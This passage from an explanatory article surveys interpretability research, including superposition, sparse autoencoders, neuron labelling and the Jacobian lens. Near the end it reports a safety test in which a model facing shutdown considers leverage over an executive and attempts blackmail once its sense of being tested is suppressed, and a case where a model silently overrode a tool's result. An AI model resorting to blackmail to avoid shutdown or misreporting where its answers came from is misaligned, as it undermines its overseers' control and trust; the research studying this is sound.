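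| What the researchers varied | Flip rate with less diverse data | Flip rate with more diverse data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | near 0% (200 examples) | 100% (100,000 examples) |
| Size of vocabulary | 0% (50 words) | close to 100% (500 words or more) |
| Number of patterns, with 100 words | 5% (2 patterns) | 95% (10 patterns) |
| Share of words tied to a single role | near 0% (all words) | 98% (no words) |

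The first row is the least surprising, because networks trained on 200 examples never learned to solve new problems. The last row is more informative. In that experiment, some words appeared in training only as A and others only as B, so a network could succeed by memorising which words were which. Every network scored close to 100% on new problems of the same kind, whether or not it had learned an abstract rule. When Li and Webb reversed the words' roles in the test, the networks that relied on memorised words failed. A well-chosen behavioural test therefore revealed a difference that ordinary test scores could not, without anyone inspecting the networks' internals.

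The design of the network mattered much less. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer that seemed useful for handling symbols, and the flip rate stayed at 100%, except in one version, where it was about 90%. Even a plain network with no attention reached 100%, though it took about twice as long to learn the task. On a second task, matching names with attributes, both designs reached 100%. Tying every word to one role reduced the transformer's rate on this second task to 44%.

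Training time and network size also affected the flip rate. With only 50 or 100 words, a 12-layer transformer first solved the problems with word statistics, and its flip rate rose sharply only after much more training. With 50 words, a two-layer transformer took longer to learn the task, but its flip rate was already 96% when it did. The smaller network apparently didn't have enough capacity for the larger one's statistical solution.

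These results help answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint that nothing about a network guarantees systematicity. Training data guarantees it, as far as anything does, when the data is so varied that shortcuts no longer work. But the networks developed only the first of the three kinds of head that Yang and colleagues had found, and applied the rule to the new words by a different method. Li and Webb suspect that the other two need a greater variety of rules. Nobody knows how well these results carry over to a model trained on the whole internet, where some subjects are extremely varied and others come up in only a few fixed forms.

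### Answers without the middle step

The obvious way to work out when the director of the film *Cape Fear* was born is to identify Martin Scorsese and then recall that he was born in 1942. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) examined whether models take both steps. The researchers gave the models ten examples of a task, such as film titles paired with their directors' birth years, followed by a new title. They then converted the residual stream at each layer directly into words, which the model normally does only after its last layer. If "Scorsese" ranked near the top of those words in the middle layers, the model had probably identified the director.

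In Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters, whether an intermediate result appeared depended on the task. When the model had to find the opposite of an English word and translate it into Spanish, the English opposite appeared clearly in the middle layers. For example, "bogus" led to "authentic" and then to "auténtico". But when the model correctly gave a director's year of birth, the director almost never left a trace. Even two tasks as similar as adding 10 and doubling, and adding 100 and doubling, left different traces.

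The geometry of the vectors best predicted which method the model used. For some tasks, adding the same vector to any input's vector gives roughly the answer's vector, and the model tended to skip the middle step in those tasks. How closely a task fit this pattern accounted for 65% of the variation between tasks. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a model treats a well-learned combination as a single unit and takes separate steps only when it has no such shortcut. People may do something similar when they recall that 7 × 8 is 56 instead of adding.

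The model could have represented the director in a form that the researchers' method doesn't detect. They acknowledge this, but a second way of decoding the activations gave similar results, and so did an intervention.

They also counted how often a model could do both steps separately but failed to combine them. For Llama 3 models, the rate fell from 72% of cases in the smallest to 39% in the largest. It was 18% for o4-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, and 49% for its contemporary GPT-4o, which does not. Current models are much stronger, so these figures are probably out of date.

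The best-known evidence that language models use intermediate steps comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the answer became "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used "Texas" as an intermediate result, but the researchers also found a path from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypassed Texas.

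The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they worded their questions differently. The question about Dallas mentions a state, which is the kind of thing the model needs to find first. Khandelwal and Pavlick usually left such hints out because the hints might encourage the model to take both steps. Language models can evidently answer with or without the intermediate step, and a model may not use a circuit found with one wording when the question is worded another way.

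### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues found that several language models do simple arithmetic in a more piecemeal way. Much of the computation happens in a small set of neurons, each of which follows a crude rule. For 226 − 68, one neuron might respond because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and another because it ends in 8. Each raises the probability of every answer that fits its rule, and 158 gets the most support overall, without any part of the model carrying out subtraction as a general procedure.

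A collection of such rules can be accurate for familiar numbers, but it is the opposite of the rules over variables that Marcus wanted. Arithmetic was also the one task on which McCoy and colleagues could not predict unseen pairs in GPT-OSS. The first finding is about how models calculate and the second is about how a model stores the numbers it has been given, but both suggest that arithmetic, which looks like the most symbolic subject, is among the least systematic inside these models. One possible reason is that there are only ten digits, since a small vocabulary made it easier for networks to do without abstract roles in Li and Webb's experiments.

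### One skull, two networks

Kumar and colleagues raised a more general doubt in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). They compared pairs of tiny networks that draw the same picture by computing a colour for each point. In each pair, one network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The other learned to copy the finished picture through the kind of training used for language models.

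Both networks could draw the same skull, but they were organised very differently. In the Picbreeder network, changing a single weight might open the skull's mouth and leave the rest of the face intact. In the trained network, similar changes distorted the picture in ways that made no sense. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure fractured, because it separately computed things that belong together, such as the two sides of a symmetrical face, and entangled, because things that should be independent affected one another. They hypothesise that large models have the same problem and that good output hides it.

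The comparison proves that perfect output doesn't guarantee good internal structure, but it is much weaker evidence about language models. A network that learns a single picture has the least diverse training data imaginable, and Li and Webb's results suggest it would develop little reusable structure. Moving "clever" to the lawyer is the same sort of test as opening the skull's mouth, and GPT-OSS usually passed. But McCoy and colleagues chose tasks with known rules so that they could guess the roles. Kumar's hypothesis could still be true of all the tasks whose rules nobody can write down.

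### Scoring the models against the six properties

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues' list of six properties of a language of thought gives a way to compare all these findings.

| Property | Best evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | Researchers can replace one word inside GPT-OSS and leave the others intact | Shown in four domains |
| Role-filler independence | The formula of McCoy and colleagues predicts pairs it has never seen | Shown, except in arithmetic |
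| Predicate-argument structure | "Clever" can move to the lawyer, and identifiers link "tall" to Bob | Shown for narrow tasks |
| Abstract content | Heads in Llama 3 represent A and B whatever the words are | Shown for narrow tasks |
| Inferential promiscuity | "Texas" leads to "Austin" before the model writes anything | Shown for narrow tasks, with clear exceptions |
| Logical operators | None of these experiments isolates one | Untested |

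The first two results are the most secure, though they come from short, artificial inputs, and the edits failed about one time in ten.

Predicate-argument structure requires more than grammar. GPT-OSS might record only that "clever" is the adjective in the object's phrase, not that the lawyer is clever. The binding identifiers are better evidence because the model uses them to answer a question about Bob.

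The Texas example and the chains of variables count as inferential promiscuity because the models reached the answer without writing out any steps. The film director example does not count. The model could name the director and recall the director's year of birth, but it apparently did not use the first fact to reach the second.

GPT-OSS solved syllogisms containing "no", "some" and "not", and the formula includes these words as fillers. But this shows only that the model keeps track of where the words are. To count as a logical operator, the model's representation of "not" in "not a painter" would also have to work in "not raining". Researchers could test this by finding the state for "not" in one kind of sentence and transplanting it into very different ones.

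The evidence for independent roles comes mostly from GPT-OSS, the evidence for abstract variables from Llama 3, and the Texas step from Claude, so these findings can't test Quilty-Dunn and colleagues' prediction that the properties occur together. It is still possible that no single representation in any of these models has more than two or three of the properties.

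## Are the individual parts of a network readable?

McCoy and colleagues could find roles and fillers in GPT-OSS because they knew the grammar of the sentences they gave it. An inspector looking for something she doesn't expect can't rely on such knowledge, so she has to start with the parts of the network and work out what each one does. Neurons are the obvious parts to try, since each one adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream. If each neuron stood for one recognisable thing, she could read a computation from the active neurons.

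### The neuron for cats and cars

In early image networks, researchers found many neurons that respond to one recognizable feature, and some, called polysemantic neurons, that respond to several unrelated ones. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. According to AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons*, nobody could find a feature shared by cats and cars that would explain this. When the neuron fires, an inspector learns only that the picture probably contains a cat or a car.

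### Three features in two numbers

The usual explanation was superposition, the overlapping of features in a network that has too few neurons for them. Suppose a network has only two numbers in which to record three things, and gives them these directions:

- cat: (1, 0)
- car: (−0.5, 0.87)
- clock: (−0.5, −0.87)

The three directions are 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product with that feature's direction and treats a negative result as zero.

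| In the picture | Activation | Cat reading | Car reading | Clock reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| cat and car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| cat, car and clock | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature that is present alone comes through perfectly, but two present together come through at half strength, and three cancel out. Overlap is therefore worthwhile if the features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely present, because they then rarely occur together. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to represent more features than they had numbers for, and the networks learned arrangements like this one when the features were sparse. But the first of the two numbers changes for cats, cars and clocks, so anyone who looked at it alone would see a polysemantic neuron.

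Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, which *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines as linearly representing more features than the activations have dimensions. A network that represents two features with two numbers might use the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Their dot product is zero, so the features don't interfere, yet each number responds to both features. To read each feature separately, an inspector only has to look along the right directions.

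Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that researchers have mostly studied superposition with features that are sparse and unrelated. But in real text, "cat" and "kitten" often appear together. Overlap between their representations does little harm, because one word is good evidence for the other. A network trained on real text might therefore mostly overlap the representations of related features.

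### Sparse autoencoders

If networks do use superposition, neurons are the wrong parts to read, and analysts need to recover the overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that they train on a model's activations for this purpose. It turns an activation x into a much longer list of numbers f₁, f₂ and so on, none of them negative. It then rebuilds x by multiplying each number by a direction of fixed length:

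x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the autoencoder's weights and directions to minimise

squared error of the rebuilt activation + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

As in Rudin's list of rules, λ sets the penalty for complexity. This penalty pushes most of the numbers to zero, so each activation becomes a sum of a few directions. Given enough activations from the network above, learning the directions for cat, car and clock would minimize the loss. Analysts then label each number by looking at the inputs that make it large. Anthropic used a related method to find the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

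The features an analyst finds depend on the settings they choose. With a longer list, a feature for cars may split into features for several kinds of car. The penalty can also leave gaps in a general feature. For example, a feature for words that begin with S may not fire on "snake" because a separate snake feature already accounts for the activation. Two analysts can therefore get different lists of features from the same model, and neither list is obviously the right one.

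The rebuilt activations also lose some information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting a sparse autoencoder at a single layer usually made a language model about as bad at prediction as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He thought many people had missed this because papers reported the damage as a small rise in loss, a standard measure of how wrong a model's predictions are. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because loss gets harder to reduce as it falls. The features may therefore miss some of the sophisticated behaviour that inspectors care about most.

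Practical results were also disappointing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) cites a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues, which found that sparse autoencoders often fail to generalise. This is a serious fault in a tool that people hoped would catch misbehaviour in new situations.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons were as sparse as the features learned by an autoencoder, and they built a method for tracing circuits directly through the neurons. This removed one of the main reasons for using learned features, which was the assumption that tracing how a model reached an answer through its neurons would leave an analyst with too many parts.

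### "Already clean"

Cammarata, who had helped describe the cat-and-car neuron, went further in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argued that he and other researchers had misread their best examples of superposition. He had moved from OpenAI to Goodfire, a company that does interpretability research.

A news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), gives the researcher's new explanation of the famous neuron that responds to cats and cars, which is that it detects a V shape common to both. That is plausible, but people can find some resemblance between almost any two things when they need one. A better test would be to check whether the neuron responds to V shapes that belong to neither cats nor cars.

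*Zoom In* also described a car feature that seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata, who found that circuit with Chris Olah, now says that no later neuron uses the combination, and he knows of no other published example.

His experiments with InceptionV1 are stronger evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were readable. When he retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, but the same size and training data, he judged 99% to 100% of them easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. If small networks save space by superposition, each neuron should instead have responded to more unrelated things.

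For language models, Cammarata gives only preliminary estimates. Neurons in current models can output negative as well as positive numbers, so they can subtract their vector from the residual stream as well as add it. He calls each sign a pole of the neuron. In audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. By comparison, when Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI, also published in 2023, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

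Cammarata attributes the improvement to better tools and newer models, but the 90% figure also depends on which responses he counts. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Someone who counts the weak responses will conclude that the neuron has more functions. Cammarata warns readers not to treat the number as precise.

He explains most of the remaining untidiness by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect related ones as well during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This is better than arbitrary packing, because an analyst can learn why the patterns belong together. But someone who sees the neuron fire still needs to find out which pattern caused it.

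### Three tests of one model

In November 2026 Cammarata and four colleagues published a more systematic study. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many groups of neurons, called experts, and a component called the router selects a few of them for each token.

They first tested whether the model needs most of its neurons to process each token. For every token, they kept the most strongly activated neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. If this result holds up, an inspector can ignore most neurons at any given moment. But Bushnaq's warning about small rises in loss also applies here, because an average over ordinary text could hide larger damage on the few tokens that need careful reasoning.

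Next they asked how many different things a neuron does. They traced which earlier components made it fire and which later ones used its output, then grouped similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. This method depends less on whether two texts seem similar to a reader, because it is based on what the network does with the neuron.

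Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A separate model read the description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- It also predicted the neuron's activation token by token. The researchers switched the neuron off and substituted these predictions, which repaired 73% of the damage that they could have repaired.
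- From the descriptions, the researchers could produce text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a description that just says "Colorado" will easily separate passages about Colorado from random ones. A harder test would use passages about Utah. The result with new text is more convincing, because a bad description would be unlikely to produce a record activation. The 73% figure applies only to strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues think have most of the effect. They also accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

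### What a neuron adds

A description of what activates a neuron can miss what the neuron does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B. One neuron activates for questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for questions about who wrote the Gospel of John. In both cases, it makes the word "John" more likely. Judged by its inputs, the neuron is as polysemantic as the one for cats and cars, and an automatic description of the texts that activate it doesn't mention John.

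Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, therefore looked at the fixed vector that each neuron writes and translated it into words with a tool called the Jacobian lens. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't rule out a neuron that adds one concept when it is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative.

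They also moved the outputs of neurons to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. An inspector can therefore interpret outputs in much the same way in most layers. But they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers tried using neurons for safety work, including a study of methods meant to make models forget hazardous knowledge. Neurons chosen for their meaning generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had put into a model.

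### Larger models use more neurons

The sparsity result of Tigges and colleagues came from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group called inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They measured how many neurons each model had to keep to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. The table gives their results for dense models, which have no separate experts.

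| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so about 20 times as many are needed, and a person inspecting the model has more to read.

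inneratom-ai also found that the original test had left out a shared expert, which is always on. When they counted it, the model that Goodfire studied kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if they ranked all the neurons together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked unusually selective mainly because the router had already sorted the tokens into similar groups.

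This doesn't contradict Cammarata's estimate that 90% of poles have one main function, because the group didn't label any neurons. But it means that a 92.2% cut in one model is a poor guide to how much work it would take to inspect another.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a more basic objection. People want to look inside models mainly because models do unexpected things in unfamiliar situations, so labels that work on ordinary text may fail where inspectors need them. The post proposes trying the labels on gibberish, on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, on strange tokens known to upset models, and on prompts written to get around safety training. These would be good tests because a neuron's label is really a prediction about text that nobody has tried.

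### A crowded stream

Even if neurons turn out to be readable, superposition may still occur elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, believes that transformers use superposition in the residual stream but not in their neurons. Superposition is much more necessary in the stream because many neurons share it. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, all 458,752 neurons read from and write to a stream of only 4,096 numbers. Computing with overlapping features in neurons would also cause the kind of interference that weakened the cat and the car, and Linsefors thinks that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the overlap saved.

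Her view fits the case of a small network that appeared to compute 100 functions with only 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the network's advantage to an accidental mixing of the inputs in its task. When the researchers removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared. The network is only a toy example, but it had been one of the cases that seemed to show neurons computing in superposition.

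If Linsefors is right, an inspector might be able to read individual neurons but not individual numbers in the stream between them.

### Explanations of a dead salmon

A readable label can also be wrong. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. In a standard analysis, spots in the fish's brain appeared to respond to the photographs. The researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, and at the usual threshold about 50 in every 1,000 tests give a positive result by chance.

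Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability methods can produce false findings, like the brain scans that appeared to show activity in a dead salmon. They randomized all the weights of BERT, an older language model, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Some activations still correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe trained on the activations could predict this with some success. The usual correction for testing many activations at once should remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because even a random network gives each word its own vector, and a probe can learn which vectors tend to occur in bad reviews. It would then be using information about the words that the network had merely passed along.

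Other researchers have found the same problem with more elaborate methods. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues, in which sparse autoencoders extracted interpretable-looking features from untrained transformers. Interventions can mislead too. Also in 2025, Sutter and colleagues showed that an analyst can match an explanation to a random network if the method allows a flexible enough translation between the two. McCoy and colleagues partly guarded against this by using a rigid formula and testing it on pairs that hadn't been used to fit it.

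A trained network can also have several explanations that fit equally well. Suppose one part of a network takes two signals, each normally 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. It might be taking the smaller of the two, multiplying them, or adding them, subtracting 1 and replacing any negative result with 0. All three procedures give the same answer on normal inputs. But if a researcher sets both signals to 0.5, they give 0.5, 0.25 and 0, so a well-chosen intervention can tell them apart.

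Redundancy can also hide what a part does. If either of two routes through a network is enough to produce an answer, switching one off leaves the answer unchanged, and an analyst may wrongly conclude that that route plays no part.

Méloux and colleagues separate four faults that people often run together, and these call for different remedies.

| Fault | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The explanation changes with the data or the random starting point | Repeat the analysis, report the uncertainty, and correct for the number of tests |
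| Poor fit | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind predicts badly | Report the remaining error |
| Several explanations fit | Three procedures match the same outputs | Permit fewer kinds of explanation, or use more specific interventions |
| Measuring the wrong thing | A probe can read a concept, so the analyst says that the network computes it | Compare the result with a network that can't have learned the concept |

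The comparison in the last row is easy to make, because researchers can run the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. They can also randomise one block of layers to test whether an effect depends on it, or use a copy from partway through training. When Méloux and colleagues applied this kind of test to probes, some findings disappeared and many effects became much smaller.

Goodfire's 95% accuracy needs to be compared with the score on a random network. A neuron in an untrained network might also happen to fire mostly at "Colorado", and an agent could describe it well enough to predict when it would fire. This control matters less for the experiment that removed 92.2% of neuron activations and for the 73% repair, because an untrained network has no skill at prediction to preserve or repair.

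Méloux and colleagues also recommend treating an explanation as a simplified model for answering a stated range of questions with a known error rate, instead of looking for the one true account of the network. Rudin objected to such models because they must be wrong somewhere. That objection still holds, but a person who knows where the model is reliable can at least decide when to use it.

### From labelled neurons to one decision

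Even if these problems were solved and every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a correct label, a person reading one label per second would take more than three days without a break to read the labels for a single token. By inneratom-ai's count, the model needs about 286,000 neurons for each token, so a reply of 100 tokens would involve nearly 29 million activations.

The labels also wouldn't show how the neurons work together. For example, the labels "cat", "dog" and "chase" don't show which animal is chasing the other. A neuron's effect may depend on which others are active, and 286,000 neurons form about 41 billion pairs. A diagram of the connections would help, but if the residual stream is as crowded as Linsefors thinks, the diagram would include many accidental links between neurons whose vectors overlap.

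The chess program Dennett describes, which tends to bring its queen out early, has the same problem on a tiny scale. A language model has far more parts, and no programmer chose how they interact.

Narrower questions are easier to answer. To find out why a model answered "Austin," an analyst can look for the neurons that raised the probability of that word and ignore most of the rest, as Arora and colleagues do when they trace circuits. But the analyst has to know which question to ask, and one who is worried about a hidden aim may not know where in a long task it affected the model's behavior.

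This helps to explain why experts reacted so differently to Cammarata's essay. The news report on the essay quotes an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. This figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be about right, because Hilton's is about the whole computation and Cammarata's is about labels for single neurons. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but thought it didn't change the overall picture much, and Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Cammarata agrees that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

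Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break models down into readable components and describe how these interact. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year, towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason was that newer models solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning. The team now puts more effort into monitoring activations for misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words, and into describing a model's thinking at levels other than its smallest parts.

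## Can a model's reasoning be read as words or sentences?

An inspector who labels a neuron "Colorado" knows what it responds to, but not what the model is doing with the idea of Colorado. Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a list of active concepts is not enough. If "kill" and "humans" are both active in a model, it might be representing an order to kill humans or an order not to. Even a whole proposition can mislead an inspector, because a model that represents "banks often refuse loans to this group" might be treating it as a fact, a goal, or an assumption made for the sake of argument.

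Philosophers call beliefs, desires and suppositions propositional attitudes, because each is an attitude to a proposition. Chalmers wants a "thought log" that records a system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, part of it might read:

- Goal: win this game.
- Judgement, with 80% confidence: moving the queen to f8 will win.
- Goal: move the queen to f8.

The log can't be complete, because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. It could still cover the attitudes active at a given moment. In a neural network, that means reading the activations, not the weights. Chalmers doesn't require a system to think in sentences to have these attitudes. In his loose sense, even a thermostat represents that the room is at 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70.

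A method from 2024 comes close in a small domain. Chalmers describes how Feng and colleagues trained one probe to find names in a model's activations, another to find countries, and a third to find which name belongs with which country. Together the probes produce propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". But Feng and colleagues had to choose the categories in advance, and the method finds only what the model represents as true, not its goals.

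### Reasoning that models write down

Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the text that a model produces before its answer. It already looks like a thought log because it consists of sentences, often mentions goals and degrees of confidence, and is readable by anyone who knows the language. But the text may not match the computation that produces the answer. Chalmers cites a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, which found that models' written reasoning often gave false reasons for their answers.

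A model can also reason correctly in writing and then give a different answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a problem on which Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated the right answer, 24, but gave 48. They suspected that it had memorised mathematics problems with wrong answers.

In another test, they told the same model to use a code tool for a sum whose answer was 491, and rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. They traced the computation and found that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and that this earlier result influenced the final answer more than the tool's output did. Someone reading the transcript would naturally assume the answer came from the tool.

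As Lindsey noted, models can also do more and more without writing anything. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, followed Claude Opus 4.5 as it worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 with no written steps. The number 21 became prominent in its middle layers, then 42, and finally 49. They also asked models to think about one thing while copying an unrelated sentence, and larger models generally did this better. Written reasoning therefore omits a growing part of what an inspector would want recorded.

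### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found those intermediate numbers with the Jacobian lens, the tool Shone and Dunlap used to translate neurons' outputs into words. It improves on the logit lens, the older method Khandelwal and Pavlick used to look for film directors. The logit lens reads a middle layer as if it were the last one, so it works badly in earlier layers, which may represent the same concept with different directions.

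The Jacobian lens corrects for the difference in three steps:

1. Find out how a tiny change to each number in the stream, at one layer and position, would affect each number in the last layer, at that position and all later ones. The table of these effects is a Jacobian.
2. Average the tables over many positions in 1,000 texts. The average captures what a pattern generally disposes the model to write, now or later, and not what it happens to do in one text.
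3. Multiply the activation by the averaged table, and let the model's own final step turn the result into a score for every token.

In symbols, with t for a position and t′ for the same or a later one,

J = average of ∂h(last layer, t′) / ∂h(this layer, t)

scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here h is the activation, norm rescales the vector, W compares it with every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the results into probabilities.

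In a simplified example, the stream has only two numbers. In the last layer, the first number scores "spider" and the second scores "ant". A middle layer contains (1, 3), which the logit lens would read as "ant". But if the later layers usually swap the two numbers, J turns (1, 3) into (3, 1), and the lens correctly reads "spider".

The method gives every token its own direction in each layer. Typically only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the activations that can be made by adding up a small number of these directions. J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations. The readings make little sense in the first third of the layers and mostly show the next word in the last few, so the interesting readings come from the middle layers.

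### Swapping a spider for an ant

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations and left everything else unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated this with 50 questions that need an unstated middle step. The swap produced the answer that fitted the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the middle concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, so the model apparently used the concept before it had the answer. This suggests that the swap didn't work just because the direction for "spider" contains some of the direction for "8".

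The same replacement of "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 swaps gave the expected answer, and 101 did at double strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere or represent them in directions that don't match the words for them.

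Most of what the model represents about a concept lies outside the J-space, so the researchers tested whether swapping the rest would work equally well. They built a representation of each middle concept without using the lens and split it into the parts inside and outside the J-space. Swapping the part inside changed the answer on 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder changed it on 28%, and on only 6% when they blocked its effect on the concept's J-space directions later in the network.

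### Work that doesn't show up

The J-space matters for some tasks but not others. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model processed the question.

| Task | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
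| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Notice a French sentence in the passage | Yes | Yes |

"Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these kinds of task, but only the first three answers depended on it. So an inspector who sees a word in the lens can't tell whether the model is using it.

Some information appears in the lens only when the model is asked for it. A model that continues a text with lines of fixed width has to track how many characters each line contains. No numbers appeared in the lens while Sonnet 4.5 did this, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't change where it broke the line. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked for the count, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

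They then suppressed the ten strongest J-space directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to write. Under the strongest version of this suppression, Sonnet 4.5 failed almost all the questions with an unstated middle step. It still did about as well as before at multiple-choice questions and at judging whether a text was positive or negative. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its steps. This is good evidence that a model can use written reasoning to carry results it would otherwise have to hold in the J-space.

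The same experiments show a limit on what the lens can detect. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that training could make a bad behaviour so automatic that it bypasses the J-space. The behaviour would then resemble the chess program's habit with its queen.

### "Fake" and "fictional" in a blackmail test

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model with access to a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down that day and is having an affair. The lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" as Sonnet 4.5 read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" as it read about the shutdown. But "fake" and "fictional" had also appeared early on.

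Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. The researchers then removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments, such as "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and "simulation". After that, the model explicitly mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or 7%.

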